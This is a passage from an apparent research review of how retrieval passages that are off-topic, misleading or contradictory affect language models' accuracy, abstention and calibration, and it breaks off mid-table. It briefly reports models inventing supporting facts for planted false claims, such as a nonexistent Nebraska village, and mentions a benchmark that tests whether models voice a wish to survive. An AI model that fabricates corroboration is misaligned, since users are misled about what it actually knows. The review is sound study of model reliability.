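*Task Matters*, by Sun, Bai and Dredze, also shows the effect of instructions. They first looked for answers that a model gave consistently across differently worded questions. They then wrote tasks that required the passage, the model's own knowledge or both, and varied whether the passage agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answers that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one attributes them to a dance party.

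When the task required GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. The drop shows a large failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't measure how often the answers were false, because the plausible contradictions came from question sets with more than one acceptable answer. A model that switched to the passage's answer may still have given a defensible one.

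Models also failed in the other direction. When the task called for using only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage absurdly contradicted what the model had learned than if it agreed. This seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that models comply almost perfectly with document-only instructions. But his passages were single sentences that stated the answer outright, while the tasks in *Task Matters* often required some inference from a longer text, which gives stored knowledge more chance to interfere. When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, contradiction made little difference.

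Conflict can also distort the scoring of such experiments. Many researchers use a second model to grade free-text answers, and that model has its own stored knowledge. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommends motor oil and sandpaper for toothache. A model answered from the passage, as instructed, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grader with this bias would undercount how often models follow the passage. On 50 graded answers, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two humans.

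### How the two answers compete inside the model

One explanation for these shifts is that different parts of the model promote different answers. Some attention heads would copy 1891 from the passage while others retrieve the stored 1889. Both add to the scores for the next token, and small changes in the prompt could determine which answer scores higher.

There is some evidence that heads specialise in this way. According to Sun and colleagues, Jin and colleagues identified some heads that specialise in stored knowledge and others that specialise in the supplied text, and proposed switching off or altering the ones that cause trouble. Jeripity Venkata adds that this is a head's main function, not its only one. But Fouilhé and colleagues report that later work by Li and colleagues found that heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effect of changing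 several heads together isn't always the sum of their separate effects. This makes it risky to switch off a "memory head" permanently.

Fouilhé and colleagues also examined at which layer a preference between the stored and supplied answers appears. They converted the model's internal state after each layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This method shows where a preference becomes readable, but not which components produced it.

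### Resisting false passages without rejecting true ones

A model that rarely follows false passages may be judging them well, or it may be ignoring everything it reads. *ClashEval* (2024) distinguishes the two by reporting separately on cases where only the model's prior answer was right and cases where only the supplied text was right. The last column below is the average of the two success rates. A model that always followed the text, or always ignored it, would average 50%.

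| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the wrong text | Adopted the right text | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 53.9% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct text equally often, but GPT-4o accepted wrong text about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore resist false passages better without rejecting more true ones. The cases with correct text differ from those with wrong text, though, and a model can do well partly because it held its wrong answers weakly. A calibrated model should give up a weakly held answer more readily than a strongly held one. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages won't describe current systems.

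### Confidence under conflict

Longpre and colleagues tested whether a conflict lowers confidence by comparing the model's confidence on each question with the original passage and with the altered one. If the alteration had no effect, confidence would be higher with the original passage about half the time. For the model trained on Natural Questions, it was higher 74% of the time on training questions and 64% to 74% of the time on others. Confidence dropped most often when the model gave neither the original answer nor the substituted one (87% of such replies to training questions) and least often when it kept the original answer (63%).

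A confidence threshold would therefore have caught some of these errors, but it would have been worst at catching replies that ignored the passage. But Zhou, Medina and Chawla found that false passages generally lowered uncertainty in three newer models. The two results may be compatible, because their baseline was no passage, whereas the 2021 baseline was a true passage. Adding any text that states an answer could raise confidence, even if the increase is smaller when the text contradicts what the model has learned.

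A second preprint by Jeripity Venkata, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, examined stated confidence. He gave eight models or variants 200 questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones, again with false passages. The models reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered. Among the obscure facts, fame no longer predicted whether a model followed the passage, but the model's confidence rating did. Each additional point of confidence was associated with about 38% lower odds of following the passage.

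| Reply | Mean confidence, obscure facts | Mean confidence, famous facts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the false passage | 2.98 | 4.02 |
| Matched neither answer | 3.70 | 4.42 |
| Gave the correct answer | 4.42 | 4.84 |

This pattern is roughly what calibration requires, since a passage should change a model's answer more easily when the stored answer is weak. But the models gave the rating after reading the passage and reasoning about it, so the rating may partly reflect a decision they had already made. It also isn't clear whether the averages include replies to a prompt that told models to rely only on the document. Under that prompt, a high rating for a false answer would not be a mistake.

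The results for famous facts are more worrying. When models followed a passage that contradicted a famous fact, they rated the wrong answer 4.02 out of 5 on average. Models rated right answers higher on average, which helps with ranking, but a user who trusts any answer rated 4 or above would accept many of these errors.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to be an exception, with almost no correlation between rating and decision (−0.02 in its standard version). The preprint attributes this to Claude confidently following documents it was told to ignore. That explanation doesn't fit well, because the correlation was −0.59 on obscure questions in a subset that includes the prompts telling it to ignore the document. GPT-4o showed a similar change, from −0.23 overall to −0.73 in the matching subset. The overall figures also include the document-only prompt, where nearly every reply follows the passage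 and the rating refers to the document. Pooling these different tasks probably hid much of the relationship in both models.

The model's reasoning was less informative than its rating. One passage claimed that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, was a politician. Claude followed the passage under one prompt and rejected it under another, but both times it gave a rating of 4 and recited the same facts about his comet and his guitar teaching. Across 71 such pairs of opposite answers, the reasoning was almost as similar (0.78) as in pairs with the same answer (0.82), compared with 0.14 for unrelated questions.

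Some replies invented support for the false claim. When told that The Hague was in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick described a nonexistent village of that name in Nebraska. An automatic check flagged 15.2% of Llama's replies that followed the passage for claiming this kind of independent knowledge, or about 9% after correcting for false alarms. The rates for the other models were 3.6% to 6.2% before that correction.

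### Clean, mixed and poisoned passages

Yigit-Sert used the 100 questions on common misconceptions to compare the effects of true and false passages. Each prompt contained three passages, of which zero to three were false. LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote the false passages under instructions to contradict the right answer in a confident, encyclopedic tone. The table shows each model's override rate, the study's term for how often a model failed on questions it had answered correctly closed-book.

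| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The top row makes the other rows hard to interpret, because GPT-4o failed on 28 of the 74 questions it had answered correctly even when all the passages were clean. With three false passages, it failed on 42, a net increase of 14. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the net increase was 7, and two false passages were as harmful as three. The LLaMA rates also fit a total of 48 questions, not the 49 given in the text.

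The failures with clean passages were probably not conflicts. A search program picked these passages from Wikipedia, using a query that included the right answer, but nobody checked that they contained it. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.61 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones on Yigit-Sert's three-point scale of tone, which runs from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). The clean average therefore can't have been above 0.39, which means at least 60% of the clean failures were hedged. In many of these, the model may have withheld an answer it had stored, as happens with unrelated text or related passages that lack the answer.

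This also means that the increase in confidence may reflect assertive false answers replacing hedged non-answers, which is still harmful, rather than similar errors becoming more confident. In one example, GPT-4o or LLaMA first gives about 86 billion as the number of neurons in the human brain, then 97 billion after reading the false passages. But the study is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it used 100 questions and two models, and its only author rated the confidence of the answers.

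### Two confident errors specific to conflict

What counts as an error depends on both the closed-book answer and the passage.

| Closed-book answer | Passage's answer | If the model follows | If the model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Abandons a correct answer | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | Correct | Keeps an outdated or mistaken answer |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Exchanges one error for another | Keeps its error |

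In the first two rows, the model could have avoided the error by choosing the other answer. In the third, both answers are wrong, which is more common than it might seem. The five models that Jeripity Venkata tested answered only 40% to 62% of his questions correctly without a passage. On the rest, they had no correct answer for a false passage to displace, so the high rates of following false passages overstate how often models abandon correct answers.

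However, models do abandon correct answers. When the prompt quoted GPT-5.5's earlier answer in the same message as the false passage, the model followed the passage on 98.2% of the 279 questions it had originally answered correctly. Llama 4 Maverick abandoned correct answers less often than wrong ones (56.6% versus 83.0%), but none of the other four models showed a reliable difference. These figures don't measure confidence. The ratings of about 4 out of 5 for false answers on famous subjects are the closest evidence that models can make such errors confidently. Liu and colleagues' *NOVA* experiments also measured confidence with counterfactual passages.

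Keeping an outdated answer is the opposite error. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina, the men's football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before the final will have learned that Argentina are the champions, but should follow an accurate report of the match. In tests by Kortukov and colleagues, models given real documents kept only a small share of their old answers, which suggests that this error is uncommon when the document states the new answer clearly. Those models are old, though, and the researchers didn't record how confident the models were when they failed to update. A report of the 2026 final would probably also mention Argentina, and the models were more likely to keep an old answer when it appeared in the document.

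An instruction that prevents one of these errors can cause the other. Telling Claude to use its own knowledge reduced how often it followed false passages to 5%, but the same instruction would also lead it to answer "Argentina" when an accurate match report contradicts that answer.

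## Do the kinds differ when one experiment compares them?

The results so far suggest that off-topic passages mostly cause refusals and planted false claims mostly cause wrong answers. But these results come from separate experiments, and differences in their models, prompts or questions could also explain the pattern. A fair comparison keeps those fixed and changes only the kind of passage. *CLADE* did this for two sorts of related page, and three more studies from 2026 cover a wider range.

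In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues added off-topic, related or false passages to a prompt that already contained the answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) compared passages that lacked the answer with a passage edited to support a wrong answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues added random documents, random chats or text written to resemble the problem.

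| Study | Kinds compared | Measures reported by kind | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Off-topic, related, counterfactual | ECE, AUROC, average stated confidence | Two open models of 8 billion parameters |
| Setiawan | Related without the answer, misleading | Abstention, copied answers, ECE | Three open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters |
| Lee and colleagues | Random documents, random chats, "hard negatives" | Accuracy | Seven models, from 4 billion parameters up to Gemini-2.5-Pro |

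Only Lee and colleagues tested models that were near the frontier at the time, and they compared the kinds of distractor by accuracy alone. All the evidence in these studies on how confidence differs by kind comes from small open models.

### Two passages added to the answer

Liu and colleagues first gave the models only a passage that answered the question, then added two passages of one kind. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the added passages, which the researchers meant to be about as long as the answering passage. Length should therefore not explain differences between the kinds, though it could explain why three passages have a different effect from one. The models gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

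The table averages the appendix results over four question sets and over the three possible positions of the answering passage.

| Passages added | Llama-3.1-8B, ECE | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Two off-topic | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Two related | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
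| Two counterfactual | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Counterfactual passages, which support a wrong answer, did by far the most damage. Average confidence stayed about the same when the researchers added them, so most of the rise in ECE must come from a large drop in accuracy. AUROC also fell to chance level, so the models' confidence no longer helped to identify their errors.

Related and off-topic passages, by contrast, raised average confidence and increased ECE only slightly. The extra confidence may come from the presence of added text rather than its content, since in experiments by Rodionov and colleagues, Shakespeare's plays also made a model rate its unchanged reasoning more highly.

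The paper's text writes the changes as percentages, but they are percentage points. It reports that counterfactual passages raised Llama's ECE by 31.6% on two question sets, Natural Questions and Bamboogle. This must mean an increase of 0.316 on the ECE scale, because a relative increase of 31.6% would take ECE only from 0.105 to 0.138, and the appendix values average about 0.45.

Liu and colleagues also reported that off-topic passages lowered AUROC more than related ones did, but the appendix supports this for only one of the two models. These are the drops in AUROC, in points, on the same two question sets.

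| Passages added | Llama, text | Llama, appendix | DeepSeek, text | DeepSeek, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 8.6 | 13.1 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Related | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 11.5 |

In the appendix, DeepSeek shows the reverse order. Given the study's margins of error, differences of a few points are weak evidence in either direction. The safer reading is that both kinds make confidence less informative, with no reliable difference between them.

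### A conflict between passages

The counterfactual passages contradict the passage with the correct answer beside them, so this condition tests a conflict between passages. It is unknown whether they also contradict the model's stored knowledge, because Liu and colleagues sorted the passages by the correct answer, not by each model's closed-book answer.

The conflict is also lopsided on yes/no questions, because both counterfactual passages support the only wrong answer and outnumber the answering passage two to one. On StrategyQA, the yes/no set, AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 in both models, far enough below 0.5 to show that the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. On open questions, the two counterfactual passages can name different wrong answers, which makes the majority less clear.

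Passage order mattered in this condition too. Llama's average AUROC was 0.43 when the answering passage came first and 0.60 when it came last, just before the reply. Moving the answering passage made little difference with related or off-topic passages.

For Llama, Liu and colleagues also tested prompts with no answering passage at all.

| Passages in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic only | 0.27 | 0.74 |
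| Related only | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.78 | 0.42 |

If confidence exceeded accuracy throughout, an ECE of 0.78 means the model averaged at least 78% confidence and was right at most 22% of the time. This is strong evidence that false passages cause confident errors even when no other passage contradicts them.

AUROC was higher with only off-topic passages (0.74) than with only the passage that answers the question (0.68). This may be because a model that has to answer from memory knows some facts and not others, and its confidence can reflect this. When the passage gives the answer, the few errors the model still makes may be harder for it to recognise.

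The "related" condition isn't entirely clean, because it includes the wrong-entity passages that count as misleading here, and the study doesn't report them separately.

### Three rules for ideal behaviour

Liu and colleagues used these results to propose three rules for how a model should respond.

- **Conflict independence:** if a counterfactual passage is present, the model should give the answer and confidence it would give with no passages.
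- **Noise invariance:** adding irrelevant passages should leave the answer and confidence unchanged.
- **Parametric fallback:** if no passage contains the correct answer, the model should ignore the passages and answer from stored knowledge.

Noise invariance is reasonable, since an off-topic passage has no information about the answer. The other two rules depend on whether a passage is true, which the model usually can't tell. In the prompt, Liu and colleagues therefore replaced those two rules with ones based on conditions the model can check. If passages contradict each other, the model should use its own knowledge, and if exactly one passage gives an answer, it should use that passage.

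Given a single false passage, the model should ignore it and answer from memory under the formal rules, but adopt the false answer under the prompt.

Outdated knowledge is a harder test of the rule. Suppose the model that still has Argentina stored as football world champions is given a report of Spain's 2026 win and an older page that names Argentina. Because the passages contradict each other, the model following the rule returns to its stored answer with its old confidence. It could then be confidently wrong even though the prompt contains the correct answer and enough information about dates to settle the conflict.

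Falling back on the stored answer can also be wrong when neither passage supports it. Suppose a model gives 1887 a probability of 0.60 as the Eiffel Tower's opening year, 1889 a probability of 0.20 and 1891 a probability of 0.05. Two independent sources, each right 90% of the time, then give 1889 and 1891. Both are evidence against 1887, even though they disagree with each other. Using the same updating calculation as for a single passage, 1889 should rise to about 0.77 and 1887 should fall to 0.03, but the rule would leave 1887 at 0.60.

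Liu and colleagues accept that a contradicting passage may be right and that stored knowledge may be stale. They defend the rule as a cautious way to calibrate confidence, not as the best way to find the right answer. But a model that copies its closed-book confidence also keeps the miscalibration. Llama's average ECE was 0.54 closed-book and 0.49 when counterfactual passages accompanied the answer. The comparison is rough because the prompts may differ, but it gives no sign that falling back strictly on closed-book confidence would improve ECE. Doing so might improve AUROC, which was 0.59 closed-book.

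Their training method fine-tunes a model on about 2,000 of its own rule-following responses, selected so that confidence matched correctness. It lowered average ECE by about 11 points compared with an ordinary prompt. In one example of the improvement, the question asks which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from, and the prompt contains one passage with the right answer, Rigel VII, and two with different wrong answers. Before training, Llama chose one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. After training, it answered "Xenon Prime", which none of the passages mention, with 10% confidence.

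The second reply is much better calibrated, and a user would know not to trust it. But it is still wrong, and the model discarded a correct answer to produce it. Across the four question sets, three of the four trained models gained between 1.2 and 1.7 points of accuracy, while Llama lost about 5. The researchers didn't separate outdated facts from other conflicts, so they didn't measure how much the rule hurts answers about facts that change.

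### Missing against misleading passages

Missing and misleading information differ most clearly in their effect on abstention, which *NOVA* does not measure separately. Setiawan built a benchmark, GRAB-RAG, to compare the two on the same questions. Every prompt contained five passages. In the "missing" condition, all five ranked highly in a search for the question but lacked the answer. In the "misleading" condition, software had replaced the correct answer in one of the five passages with a wrong one. For example, when the question was who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

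The prompt told models to use only the supplied passages and to abstain if these didn't contain enough information. The table shows how often they answered anyway.

| Model | Question set | Answered, answer missing | Answered, misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Natural Questions | 1.0% | 43.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 74.3% |
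| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 19.4% |

Models almost never answered when the answer was missing, but changing one passage made them answer 41.6% of the time on average. Asking them to reason about whether the passages were sufficient only reduced this to 37.8%. Without the instruction about abstaining, the average was 58.2%.

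Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading prompt as a failure. That is a fair measure of risk, but the models were arguably following instructions, since the prompt told them to use only the passages and the passage did contain an answer. To detect the error, they would have needed to check the claim against their own knowledge. They usually had little relevant knowledge, answering only 12.0% of these questions correctly without the passages.

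For the same reason, most of the edited passages didn't contradict a correct stored answer. Some will have contradicted a wrong one, so the condition mixes misleading and conflicting passages. Phi on HotpotQA is the closest to a purely misleading test, because that model declined to answer 95% of the questions closed-book. It also had the smallest rise in answering, from 0% to 13.6%. The small rise may have more to do with HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from more than one passage. Setiawan suggests that an edit often breaks the connection between those facts, and the model may detect the inconsistency.

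Most of the errors matched the planted answer, as expected from the definition of misleading passages. When the prompt included the abstention instruction, 63% of the answers repeated the planted answer and 3% were correct. The share of copied answers may be higher, because a reply counted only if it contained the whole planted name, not just a part such as "Archer".

Setiawan's calibration figures can't be compared with those in *NOVA*. In both conditions, Setiawan scores an abstention as correct behaviour but still compares it with the model's stated confidence. A model that always abstained with 0% confidence would therefore behave perfectly and still receive an ECE of 0.95.

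They do give a lower limit on confidence, though. Without the abstention instruction, models answered 58.2% of the misleading prompts and abstained on 41.8%, and the average ECE was 0.843. Each abstention can add at most 0.95 to the total before averaging. If m is the average confidence of the answers, then

0.418 × 0.95 + 0.582 × m ≥ 0.843

which makes m at least 0.77. The calculation uses the midpoint of each ten-point confidence group, so the true average could be as low as 0.72. More than 95% of those answers were wrong, which means the misleading passages produced many errors with high stated confidence.

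Setiawan also tested a check that bears on the fallback rules. The system abstained if the answer from the passages differed from a confident closed-book answer. This cut the share of misleading prompts it answered to 13.3%. But when the passages were accurate, the system also withheld 49.8% of the answers that the models would otherwise have got right.

Most of that loss seems to come from errors in stored knowledge. A second check used a separate program to test whether any passage contradicted the closed-book answer. For Llama on Natural Questions, it withheld 30.5% of correct answers when the passages were accurate. When Setiawan gave the program the right answer instead of Llama's closed-book one, the share fell to 1.1%. A small model's stored knowledge is therefore a poor basis for judging passages, which is a problem for any rule that relies on it whenever passages look suspicious.

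### Random documents, random chats and hard negatives

Larger models also respond differently to different kinds of added text, at least in accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on NoisyBench, their collection of eleven problem sets, which includes question answering, maths, tool use and tests of social bias. To each problem they added an unrelated document, an unrelated chat or a "hard negative", which a language model wrote for that problem. They removed any additions that helped to solve the problem.

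The table shows accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts.

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 37.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0% | 73.7% | 69.4% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0% | 69.0% | 72.3% | 67.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 74.0% | 69.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 64.0% | 63.5% | 22.2% |
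| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 68.0% | 60.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 45.0% | 47.2% | 8.1% |

Hard negatives were the most harmful for every model on this set and on average across all eleven sets. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a leading model in 2025, lost 50 points with a hard negative but only 2 with a random document, so a strong model can be barely affected by one kind of distractor and badly affected by another. Newer models may do better.

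The order isn't the same for every task. On MultihopRAG, another question set, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 41.0% with random documents and 63.3% with hard negatives. On a test of whether models express a wish to survive, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 84.4% with nothing added, 53.7% with a random chat and 82.5% with a hard negative. An earlier chat may interfere with questions about the model itself more than a document does, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

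"Hard negative" also doesn't correspond to any one of the four kinds, because a text written to resemble a problem might lack the answer, support a wrong one or include details that suggest a wrong calculation. Lee and colleagues didn't sort the texts by these differences, so we can't tell whether the large drops came from related passages, misleading ones or both.

Lee and colleagues' headline drop of up to 80% depends on their use of the harmonic mean, an unusual average in which one very low score pulls down the whole result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored only 0.8% on one tool-use test with hard negatives. With the ordinary mean, its overall score falls from 48.5% to 26.8%, a smaller but still large relative drop of 45%.

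The paper bases one of its conclusions about random text on numbers from the wrong condition. It argues that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned, citing drops on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Both lower scores come from the hard-negative condition. Random text lowered the scores far less, to 90.0% for Gemini and 87.0% for DeepSeek with random documents, and to 84.0% and 85.0% with random chats.

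Lee and colleagues also grouped distractors by their similarity to the problem, and found that greater similarity came with lower accuracy and longer reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues found that off-topic text made reasoning shorter, so accuracy can fall with either more or less reasoning. A plausible explanation is that models spend time examining text that looks relevant, but check their own work less when the text is unrelated.

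### Why entropy and stated confidence seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues found that output entropy rose as they added up to ten hard negatives, which suggests falling confidence. In *NOVA*, however, stated confidence stayed level or rose. The findings could differ because of how the studies measured confidence, whether they included a passage containing the answer, which passages they added or which models they tested.

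The measure probably explains much of it. Lee and colleagues based the score on the ten tokens with the highest entropy. These mark the most uncertain points in a reply, which may have little to do with the final answer. For example, entropy can be high at the start of a sentence, where several wordings would work, even if the reply ends by stating 90% confidence.

The score could also rise simply because the reply is longer. Suppose one token in every 200 is a highly uncertain choice. A 1,000-token reply contains five of them, so less uncertain tokens fill the other five places in the top ten. A 2,000-token reply contains ten, enough to fill every place, so its score is higher even though the model is no more uncertain per token. Hard negatives tend to lengthen reasoning, so this effect may explain some of the increase in entropy if the score covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

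Measuring uncertainty over different tokens can reverse a result. Zhou, Medina and Chawla averaged uncertainty over the most certain tokens in each reply and found that false passages generally lowered it. Uncertainty could still rise in the uncertain parts of the same reply.

Measures of confidence can also differ sharply for the same model and passages. Liu and colleagues compared stated confidence with the share of repeated samples that gave the same answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.41 with stated confidence and 0.19 with agreement between samples.

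The other strong candidate is whether the prompt includes a passage that answers the question. In *NOVA*, confidence rose when unhelpful passages appeared beside the answer. Without the answer, it seems to have fallen. On Bamboogle, Llama's closed-book ECE was 0.80. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was at least 80% and its accuracy at most 20%. With only off-topic passages in the prompt, ECE was 0.23, so average confidence and accuracy were at most 23 points apart. The model's confidence must therefore have dropped, unless off-topic text raised accuracy to about 57%, which is very unlikely.

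The same kind of passage can therefore raise or lower a model's stated confidence, depending on what else is in the prompt. Many NoisyBench problems, such as olympiad maths, come with no passage that contains the answer, so the added text can only interfere with the model's own reasoning. Lower confidence would be appropriate in those cases.

Differences between the passages seem less important. Hard negatives most resemble the related and counterfactual passages in *NOVA*, and neither kind lowered average confidence when the answer was present. But Liu and colleagues added only two passages at a time, and adding ten might have a different effect.

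The choice of models is also a weak explanation on current evidence. *NOVA* found the same pattern in an ordinary model and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons before it answers and also appears in NoisyBench. *NOVA* tested no larger models, which could behave differently. Running the DeepSeek model on the same questions with both measures, with and without the passage that contains the answer, would distinguish between the two strongest explanations.

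## How does treating the kinds as one distort the findings?

If an experiment mixes several kinds of distractor and reports a single number, that number may not match the result for any one kind. A model can look perfectly calibrated overall and be badly calibrated on every kind. The ranking of two models can also depend on how many passages of each kind the experimenter included.

### Two invented examples

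Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 with an off-topic passage in the prompt and 100 with a conflicting one, and is 80% confident in every answer.

| Passage | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 95 of 100 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |
| Conflicting | 65 of 100 | 65% | 80% | 0.15 |
| Both together | 160 of 200 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The model is underconfident by 15 points with off-topic passages and overconfident by 15 with conflicting ones, so the gaps cancel out, and someone who saw only the last row would find nothing to correct. But a user whose documents often conflict with the model would get 35 wrong answers in every 100, not the 20 its confidence implies.

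Pooling can hide miscalibration in this way, but it can't create it. If wₖ is the share of answers that come from kind k, and the confidence groups are the same throughout, then

ECE(pooled) ≤ Σₖ wₖ × ECE(k)

The ECE of the pooled results equals the weighted average of the ECEs for each kind only if, within each confidence group, the model is not overconfident on one kind and underconfident on another. Splitting the results by kind leaves fewer answers in each group. In a small group, confidence and accuracy differ by chance, which raises ECE even for a well-calibrated model, so an experiment needs enough answers for each kind of distractor.

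Pooling can distort AUROC the other way. Suppose the model is equally accurate but gives 90% confidence to every answer with an off-topic passage and 60% to every answer with a conflicting one. Within each kind, AUROC is 0.5, because confidence never varies. When the two kinds are pooled, it is 0.73, because most of the wrong answers are in the 60% group. A user could work out from the confidence which kind of passage was in the prompt, but not which answers of that kind to check.

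The second example, also with invented numbers, compares how often two models make confident errors. Model A makes them on 2% of prompts with off-topic passages and 40% of prompts with conflicting ones. Model B makes them on 8% and 20%.

| Mix of prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% off-topic, 10% conflicting | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| 50% off-topic, 50% conflicting | 21% | 14% |

A looks better in the first mix and B in the second, though the models are unchanged. The order flips when conflicting passages make up about 23% of the prompts. A benchmark's ranking is therefore useful to developers only if their own documents have a similar mix, or if the benchmark reports each kind separately so that they can reweight the results.

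### Averages in published results

Real results can differ just as much between kinds. In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test called NoiserBench and added different kinds of "noise" to a passage that answers the question. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven question sets. The last row, which the paper doesn't report, is a simple average of the three rows above it.

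| Added to the answering passage | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Off-topic passages | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| Related passages without the answer | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Counterfactual passages | 45.6% | 34.0% |
| Average of the three kinds | 73.2% | 68.1% |

Off-topic passages raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by two points, related passages lowered it by one, and counterfactual passages lowered it by 41. Averaging the three gives a loss of about 13 points, which is not close to the effect of any one kind. The small gain from off-topic passages resembles the one in *The Power of Noise*, and Qwen2-7B hardly shows it. Wu and colleagues separate "beneficial" from "harmful" noise, but their harmful group still contains both the one-point loss and the 41-point loss.

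Other researchers deliberately measure the mix as a search program returns it. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models between 5 and 100 passages from Wikipedia for each of 1,500 questions. They measured three things:

- how often answers with passages were at least as good as answers without them
- how often answers stayed as good or improved as the number of passages grew
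- how little the order of the passages mattered

The combined score is the geometric mean of the three, meaning the cube root of their product. It exceeded 80% for every model.

A model that got every question wrong, with and without passages, would get that score up to 100%, because nothing could make its answers worse. Cao and colleagues also report accuracy, which helps readers spot such cases. But the score still doesn't show whether the remaining failures come from needless refusals, guesses or false claims that the model adopted. The study also left out planted falsehoods on purpose, so its conclusion that developers can use retrieval "without overly stressing" about whether it helps may hold for Wikipedia but not for a collection with more false or outdated pages.

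### One word for several kinds

Comparing results across papers is harder still, because researchers use the same words for different kinds of passage. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called RGB and defined noisy documents as relevant to the question but without any information about the answer. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) uses the same test but describes its noise as "irrelevant or inaccurate content", which suggests off-topic or false passages instead. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise as one of the ways passages contradict each other.

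Even within RGB, the noise documents include both irrelevant and misleading ones. For a question about the name of Apple's headset, Vision Pro, some of the noise documents were articles from before the launch with the predicted name "Apple Reality Pro", and the model ChatGLM2-6B gave that as its answer. When asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, which was $18.76 billion, the same model gave the revenue from cars alone, $16.86 billion. The documents in both examples are misleading, but Chen and colleagues sorted documents by whether they contained the right answer, which groups documents containing a plausible wrong answer with those containing no possible answer.

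Papers also use "irrelevant" in different senses. For *LIT-RAGBench*, a set of questions about fictional companies, products and people, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote "irrelevant" documents that are related to the question and may contain its keywords. In *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025), irrelevant passages are random ones. The same paper calls false passages "misleading", whether or not they contradict what the model has stored. Its example passage places Northern Ireland in the United States, which would contradict what almost any current model has stored.

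*FaithEval*, by Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), has separate tasks for "unanswerable", "inconsistent" and "counterfactual" contexts. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), divides conflicts by where the two answers come from and has no category for passages that merely distract. The table maps all these labels onto the four kinds.

| Source | Label | Kind |
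|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (RGB) | Noise | Related without the answer, some misleading |
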